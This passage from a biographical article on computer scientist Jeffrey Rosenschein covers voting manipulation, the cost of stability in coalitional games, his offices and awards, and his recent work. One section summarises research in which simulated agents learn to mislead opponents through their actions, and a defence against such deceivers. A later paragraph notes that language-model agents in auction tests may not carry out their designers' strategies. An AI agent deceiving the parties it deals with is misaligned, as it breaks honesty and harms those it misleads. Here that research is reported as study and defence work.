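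They also showed that the first three conditions, which Procaccia and Rosenschein hoped would help with problems beyond voting, are too weak on their own. Their example was SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. At every length, there is an easily recognised formula that can be true and another that cannot. A distribution can meet the three conditions while putting almost all its weight on these two formulas and a little on all the others. SAT then looks easy, although few researchers believe it is easy under every natural distribution. Erdélyi and colleagues stressed that this did not refute the voting theorem, which also uses symmetry and refinement.

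The theorem is therefore sound, but "susceptible to manipulation" is too strong a term for what Procaccia and Rosenschein proved. They applied it to any rule that an algorithm can usually manipulate on just one junta distribution, so the term means little unless that distribution represents others well. The result for the uniform distribution does not have this problem, though real voters do not vote at random.

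Later results were mixed. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, described a theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan on elections with three candidates. If the voting rule treats the candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship, then for at least one voter, the probability that a random false vote succeeds falls no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of voters. The theorem implies that manipulation is possible too often for complexity to rule it out, but not that it is easy in most elections. Tom Coleman and Vanessa Teague found in experiments that a simple greedy method failed to manipulate most random elections.

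### The cost of stability

In his work on coalitions, Rosenschein studied what keeps a group together when some members could do better by leaving. Cooperative game theory describes this by listing how much each possible coalition could earn. A division of the whole group's earnings is stable if no smaller coalition could earn more alone than its members receive. The set of stable divisions is called the core, and in some games it is empty.

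Suppose three players can share a prize of 1, but any two of them can also win it without the third. If each receives 1/3, two players have 2/3 between them and can gain by leaving to share the whole prize. Every other division also gives some pair a reason to leave. To prevent this, each of the three pairs would have to receive at least 1. Each player belongs to two pairs, so twice the total payment would have to be at least 3, and the total at least 3/2, but the prize is only 1.

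In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) considered an outside party that offers the players extra money if they all stay together. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that makes a stable division possible. Here it is 1/2, and the cheapest stable division gives each player 1/2. The seven authors included Rosenschein, Meir, Michael Zuckerman and Jörg Rothe, who had co-written the critique of junta distributions.

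More generally, if any k of n equal players can win a prize of 1, the cost of stability is n/k − 1. It is zero if all the players are needed, and almost 1 if 51 out of 100 are enough. The cost can be much higher in other games. If separate coalitions never lose by merging, then for large n it can approach √n − 1 times what the whole group earns, which would be nine times for 100 players.

Bachrach and colleagues also studied how hard it is to compute the cost in weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches a threshold. These games can represent bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Computing the exact cost is intractable when the weights can be very large, but there is an efficient method for small weights and a good approximation for large ones. They also found a simple way of dividing payments that never pays out more than twice the smallest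 stable total. That total includes the prize, so the subsidy can more than double. With a prize of 1 and a smallest stable total of 3/2, for example, the simple method might pay out as much as 3, which would raise the subsidy from 1/2 to 2.

The cost of stability is the amount an outside party must pay to keep all the players together, but it does not show whether keeping them together is worth that amount. In the three-player game, two players would have won the same prize without the third, so paying 1/2 makes sense only if the outside party has some other reason to keep the third. The group developed the idea in several more papers, including one on players who can cooperate only with certain others, and a long journal article in 2018.

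### Collaboration beyond Jerusalem

Rosenschein worked closely with Vincent Conitzer, who was then at Duke University and now directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. In the abstract of his talk at the 2025 workshop on Rosenschein's work, Conitzer recalled that one of his first grants, for "Computational Aspects of Social Choice in Multiagent Systems", was joint with Rosenschein. He said the grant was formative in his career and introduced him to Rosenschein's group.

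Conitzer and Rosenschein wrote a 2009 paper with Procaccia, Michael Zuckerman and Lirong Xia on manipulation by groups of voters with equal weights. In 2011 they worked with Zuckerman and Piotr Faliszewski to combine the group's two main subjects, voting and coalitions, by studying manipulators as a coalition whose members may want different winners. Rosenschein also worked with Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and others on agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan first.

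### Deception and theory of mind

In the 1990s, Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied postmen who lie about their letters. Rosenschein returned to deception with Nitay Alon, this time studying agents that mislead others through their actions. Alon did his doctorate at the Hebrew University and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he worked with the neuroscientist Peter Dayan and with Lion Schulz. They studied theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another agent believes and wants.

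Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller knows the distances and sees the choice, but does not know how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer buys one of the two. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

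Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. A naive buyer would gain 0.5 by walking to the orange and lose 0.5 by walking to the apple, so it usually takes the orange. That choice suggests to the seller that the buyer values the orange at 9 or more, and the seller raises the price. A more sophisticated buyer takes the apple, giving up 1 in the first round to get a cheaper orange in the second.

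The researchers built agents at five levels, each of which reasons about the level below:

| Level | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Chooses the best fruit for the walk and ignores the seller |
| 0 | Seller | Takes the choice as honest evidence and sets prices to match |
| 1 | Buyer | Sometimes chooses the less wanted fruit to mislead the seller |
| 2 | Seller | Ignores choices that would be cheap to fake, but trusts costly ones |
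| 3 | Buyer | Tries to mislead the sceptical seller, but has little room to do so |

The agents became deceptive and suspicious because they maximised their own gains while reasoning about the other side, with no separate reward for either behaviour. Deeper reasoning also brought diminishing returns, because the level 2 seller's scepticism left the level 3 buyer with few useful tricks. Alon and colleagues emphasised that theory of mind leads to deception only when the agents' interests conflict. Their evidence comes from simulations of a single short game, and the computation needed grows so quickly with each level that people are unlikely to reason exactly this way.

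In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) studied how an agent can protect itself from an opponent that reasons more deeply than it can. They used a game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver assumes that the sender either makes random offers or has a fixed minimum it wants to keep. It refuses low offers from a sender with a minimum to get higher offers later, but accepts any offer from a random sender because refusing cannot change later offers.

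A deceptive sender takes advantage of this by starting with a fairly high offer, which makes it look random, and then cutting its offers sharply. The receiver does not become suspicious, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence. In the simulations, the deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

The researchers' defence has the receiver check whether the pattern of offers is typical of any type of sender it knows, and whether its own total earnings are within the range expected for that type. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it doesn't understand the sender and refuses every later offer. Refusing hurts both sides, but a deceiver that can predict the refusal has a reason to behave better. In the simulations, deceptive senders varied their offers and left the receiver more money, or, if they wanted to keep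 at least half, mostly avoided dealing with it. A second, zero-sum game gave similar results.

When the defence was set strictly, the receiver mistook truly random senders for deceivers and lost money by refusing their offers. The threat works only if the deceiver knows that the receiver will carry it out. It must therefore be binding, as promises were in Rosenschein's 1985 model. Alon and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2026.

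## Offices, honours and present position

Rosenschein did much of his work on voting and coalitions while holding administrative posts. He spent about eight and a half years running two departments and then the School of Computer Science and Engineering at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and he also held several senior offices in his field. The dates below come from his university home page, except for the date of the 2003 post, which comes from an ACM SIGAI award citation.

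| Dates | Office | Body |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 to October 2000 | Chair of Computer Science | Hebrew University |
| 2003 | General co-chair | AAMAS |
| October 2003 to June 2007 | Chair of Computer Engineering | Hebrew University |
| July 2004 to June 2007 | President | IFAAMAS |
| January 2008 to December 2013 | Co-editor-in-chief | *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* |
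| June 2008 to June 2010 | Chairman | Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| October 2011 to September 2014 | Head of the School | Hebrew University |
| 2015 to 2020 | Trustee | International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) |
| June 2016 | Program co-chair | International Workshop on Computational Social Choice (COMSOC) |
| 2016 to 2021 | Steering committee member | COMSOC |
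| 2018 | General chair | IJCAI, combined with the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) |

AAMAS is the main annual conference on multiagent systems, and IFAAMAS is the non-profit foundation that sponsors it. Rosenschein helped to run the second AAMAS, in Melbourne, and became president of the foundation the following year. During his term, the conference was held in Utrecht, Hakodate and Honolulu, and in 2006 the foundation created its Influential Paper Award, which he later won twice. He chaired Computer Engineering throughout this period, when his group also began working on voting and coalitions.

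Rosenschein was co-editor-in-chief of the journal, first with Michael Wooldridge and then with Peter Stone. His 2025 biography gives the dates as 2008 to 2014, but the home page's more precise December 2013 is the better end date. The biography's 2014 may refer to the handover at the new year. He was still a coordinating editor in October 2023.

IJCAI covers the whole of AI, so his posts there took him beyond his own specialism. He had presented *Deals Among Rational Agents* there in 1985, and in 2018 he was in overall charge of the conference when it met in Stockholm jointly with ECAI. His posts at COMSOC were closer to his research. He was a program co-chair of its sixth workshop, held in Toulouse two months after the publication of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, to which he had contributed.

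### Awards and fellowships

Rosenschein's first major research award was for his oldest well-known paper. In 2007, the second year of the Influential Paper Award, IFAAMAS honoured *Deals Among Rational Agents*, in which he and Michael Genesereth let agents with conflicting goals make binding deals. The other two winners were a 1991 paper by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff on agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and a 1996 article by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus on how groups plan together.

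Rosenschein was still president of IFAAMAS when it presented that award at the Honolulu conference in May 2007. The foundation's list of winners does not name the people who chose them, which makes the award weaker evidence of outside opinion. But the paper's reputation did not depend on the award. *Readings in Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, one of the collections that reprinted *Deals* in 1988, also included two of Rosenschein's other early papers and was among the award's winners in 2009.

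The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence named him one of nine new Fellows (AAAI, 2009). Its members elect Fellows for unusual distinction and contributions sustained over at least a decade. In its citation, AAAI mentioned multiagent systems, automated negotiation and voting, and credited him with "bringing game-theoretic mechanism design into computer science". That claim is broader than those in the other citations, which refer to agents or AI, and broader than Rosenschein's own claim to have brought mechanism design into AI.

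The Hebrew University gave Rosenschein its Rector's Prize in 2011 for research, teaching and participation in the university's academic life. It also named him one of its outstanding teachers five times between 2008/2009 and 2015/2016, based on student evaluations.

Rosenschein won the 2013 ACM/SIGART Autonomous Agents Research Award, the field's main award for an individual researcher (Wooldridge, 2013). SIGART, now called SIGAI, was the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer science. The citation honoured his "pioneering work on the use of game theory in multi-agent systems" and praised his service to the field. It listed computational social choice, then one of his main subjects, alongside his older work on negotiation, planning and mechanism design. This fits IFAAMAS's description of the award as being for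 researchers whose current work is an important influence on the field.

Rosenschein gave the award talk at AAMAS in Saint Paul, Minnesota, that May. In the abstract, he recalled being asked more than 25 years earlier for a short description of his research. He had answered, roughly, that he used economic theory, voting theory and game theory to establish "appropriate foundations" for multiagent systems, and he still used that description. He planned to discuss what he called disruptions in the field, including the move to study self-motivated agents and the acceptance of mechanism design as a legitimate topic in AI. He also planned to cover wider trends in AI that had affected multiagent systems less.

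He is also a Fellow of ACM and of EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. His biographies don't give the years, but he probably received both fellowships between May 2013, when his biography listed only the AAAI fellowship, and October 2023, when his home page listed all three. According to EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program*, its fellowship recognizes significant, sustained contributions to AI in Europe and is limited to 3% of the membership of its member societies.

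### The 2026 award for *Rules of Encounter*

The second Influential Paper Award went to Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin in 2026 for *Rules of Encounter*, their 1994 book on designing the rules for negotiations between computers. The other winner that year was a set of three papers from 2003 on how agents learn in games, by Amy Greenwald, Keith Hall, Junling Hu, Michael Wellman and Amir Jafari.

IFAAMAS (2026) requires a winning work to be at least ten years old when the conference opens. The committee considers whether it opened new lines of research, had a broad impact, inspired the community, or posed or solved a fundamental problem. *Rules of Encounter* was already old enough when the award began, and received it twenty years later. In 2024, when IFAAMAS honoured a 1998 article on negotiation by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings, it wrote that the article and *Rules of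 Encounter* had together laid the foundations of automated negotiation. IFAAMAS reported 1,681 citations for the article at that time, and its *Awards* (2026) lists 2,439 for the book.

According to the 2026 citation, the book helped define the field by promoting game theory and mechanism design as tools for creating protocols. Much of the earlier research in distributed AI had assumed, as the citation says, that agents shared a common goal, but Rosenschein and Genesereth had already dropped that assumption in *Deals*. The book's main addition was the design of the rules themselves.

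Maria Gini chaired the committee, whose other members were Kate Larson and Juan Antonio Rodriguez Aguilar. Gini and Larson had both been on the programme of an event in Rosenschein's honour the year before. In a field of this size, the people best qualified to judge a colleague's work often know the colleague, and the citation count and the 2024 citation both support the choice. The award shows how specialists in multiagent systems regard the book, but it is weak evidence of the book's standing among economists or in AI more widely.

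### The 2025 keynote and retirement event

Rosenschein gave a keynote at AAMAS in Detroit in May 2025. He reused the title of his 2013 talk, *Multiagent Systems, and the Search for Appropriate Foundations*, and added the subtitle "A Personal Journey and Retrospective". He and Zlotkin had presented their first joint conference paper on negotiation in Detroit in 1989.

In the abstract, Rosenschein described the talk as a personal interpretation of his 43 years in the field, beginning with his first published paper in 1982. He planned to go through his topics and results in order and point out connections between them. He also planned to offer tips for new researchers and principles for advisers, compare theory with practice, and discuss the importance of finding a scientific community.

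He also listed "AI systems' historical over-emphasis on (narrowly defined) performance" among his subjects. He does not specify in the abstract which measures of performance he had in mind or what he would put in their place. The word "historical" suggests that he was criticising a long-standing habit in AI and not only the latest systems.

At the same conference, colleagues and former students held an event to celebrate his career. It shared the last session, from 5.15 to 6 p.m., of the Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop (2025), which listed it as a "Joint Event for Faculty Retirement". Besides Gini and Larson, the programme included Ulle Endriss, Michael Wellman, Vincent Conitzer, Edith Elkind and Ariel Procaccia.

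Several of the talks were on subjects Rosenschein had worked on. Gini spoke about his conventions for automated negotiation, which he had designed many years before researchers began holding competitions between negotiating programs. Elkind, a co-author of the 2009 paper on the cost of stability, presented a new kind of weighted voting game, in which coalitions compete for several prizes instead of trying to reach a threshold. The heaviest coalition takes the largest prize, the next heaviest the second largest, and so on, and the members of each coalition share what they win.

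For example, suppose three players have weights of 5, 4 and 3, and the prizes are 10 and 6. Alone, the heaviest player wins 10, the middle one wins 6 and the lightest wins nothing. But the two lighter players can combine their weights to make 7 and win the 10, leaving the heaviest with 6. If the middle player then gets 6 of the 10 and the lightest gets 4, no player or group can do better by regrouping. Any other split is unstable, because a middle player who gets less than 6 can leave and win 6 alone, and the heaviest player can offer a better deal to a lightest player who gets less than 4. Elkind and her co-authors studied when stable outcomes exist, how efficient they are and how hard they are to compute.

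Procaccia, Rosenschein's former doctoral student, argued in the abstract of his talk that the early papers matter to current AI. He wrote that multiagent systems built with large language models were "popping up like mushrooms" and were realising the vision behind the field. He planned to revisit several of the best-known papers and explain why, in his view, they "lay the foundations for the future of the field". Conitzer planned to start his talk from a paper on voting and coalitions that he had written with Rosenschein, and to end with the implications for current work on cooperative AI.

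Part of Procaccia's argument is persuasive. Agents based on language models need rules agreed in advance when they act for different owners, just as the electronic diaries in *Rules of Encounter* did. But Rosenschein and Zlotkin's results on stability and honesty depend on each agent carrying out the strategy its designer chose, and Albayaydh and Zhao's auction tests showed that a language model may not. The early papers are therefore more useful for identifying questions that designers of these systems should ask than for predicting how the systems will behave. Procaccia was also speaking at a celebration of his former adviser, where nobody would expect him to dwell on the limits of the work.

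### Position in 2026

Rosenschein's formal status in 2026 is not entirely clear. He has been the Samuel and Will Strauss Professor of Computer Science since at least 2013, and he still used that title in his 2025 keynote biography. He was on sabbatical from 2022 to 2024 but planned to teach the introductory AI course in the spring semester of 2023–2024. The event in Detroit was billed as a retirement celebration, which suggests he had retired from his regular post or was about to.

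On 10 February 2026, however, Hebrew University announced his latest award under the heading "Hebrew University Professor Jeffrey S. Rosenschein" and described him as from its School of Computer Science and Engineering. The announcement does not mention retirement or the Strauss chair. Universities often keep using the title "Professor" for people who have retired, so the title does not show whether he has. Most likely, he retired from regular duties around 2025 and kept his connection with the university. He was still publishing that month, when the final version of his paper with Nitay Alon on defending against deceptive agents came out.

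In the two AAMAS abstracts, Rosenschein comments on how researchers should study AI and what they should value in it. Neither the abstracts nor his university home page contains a statement on AI risk or regulation.
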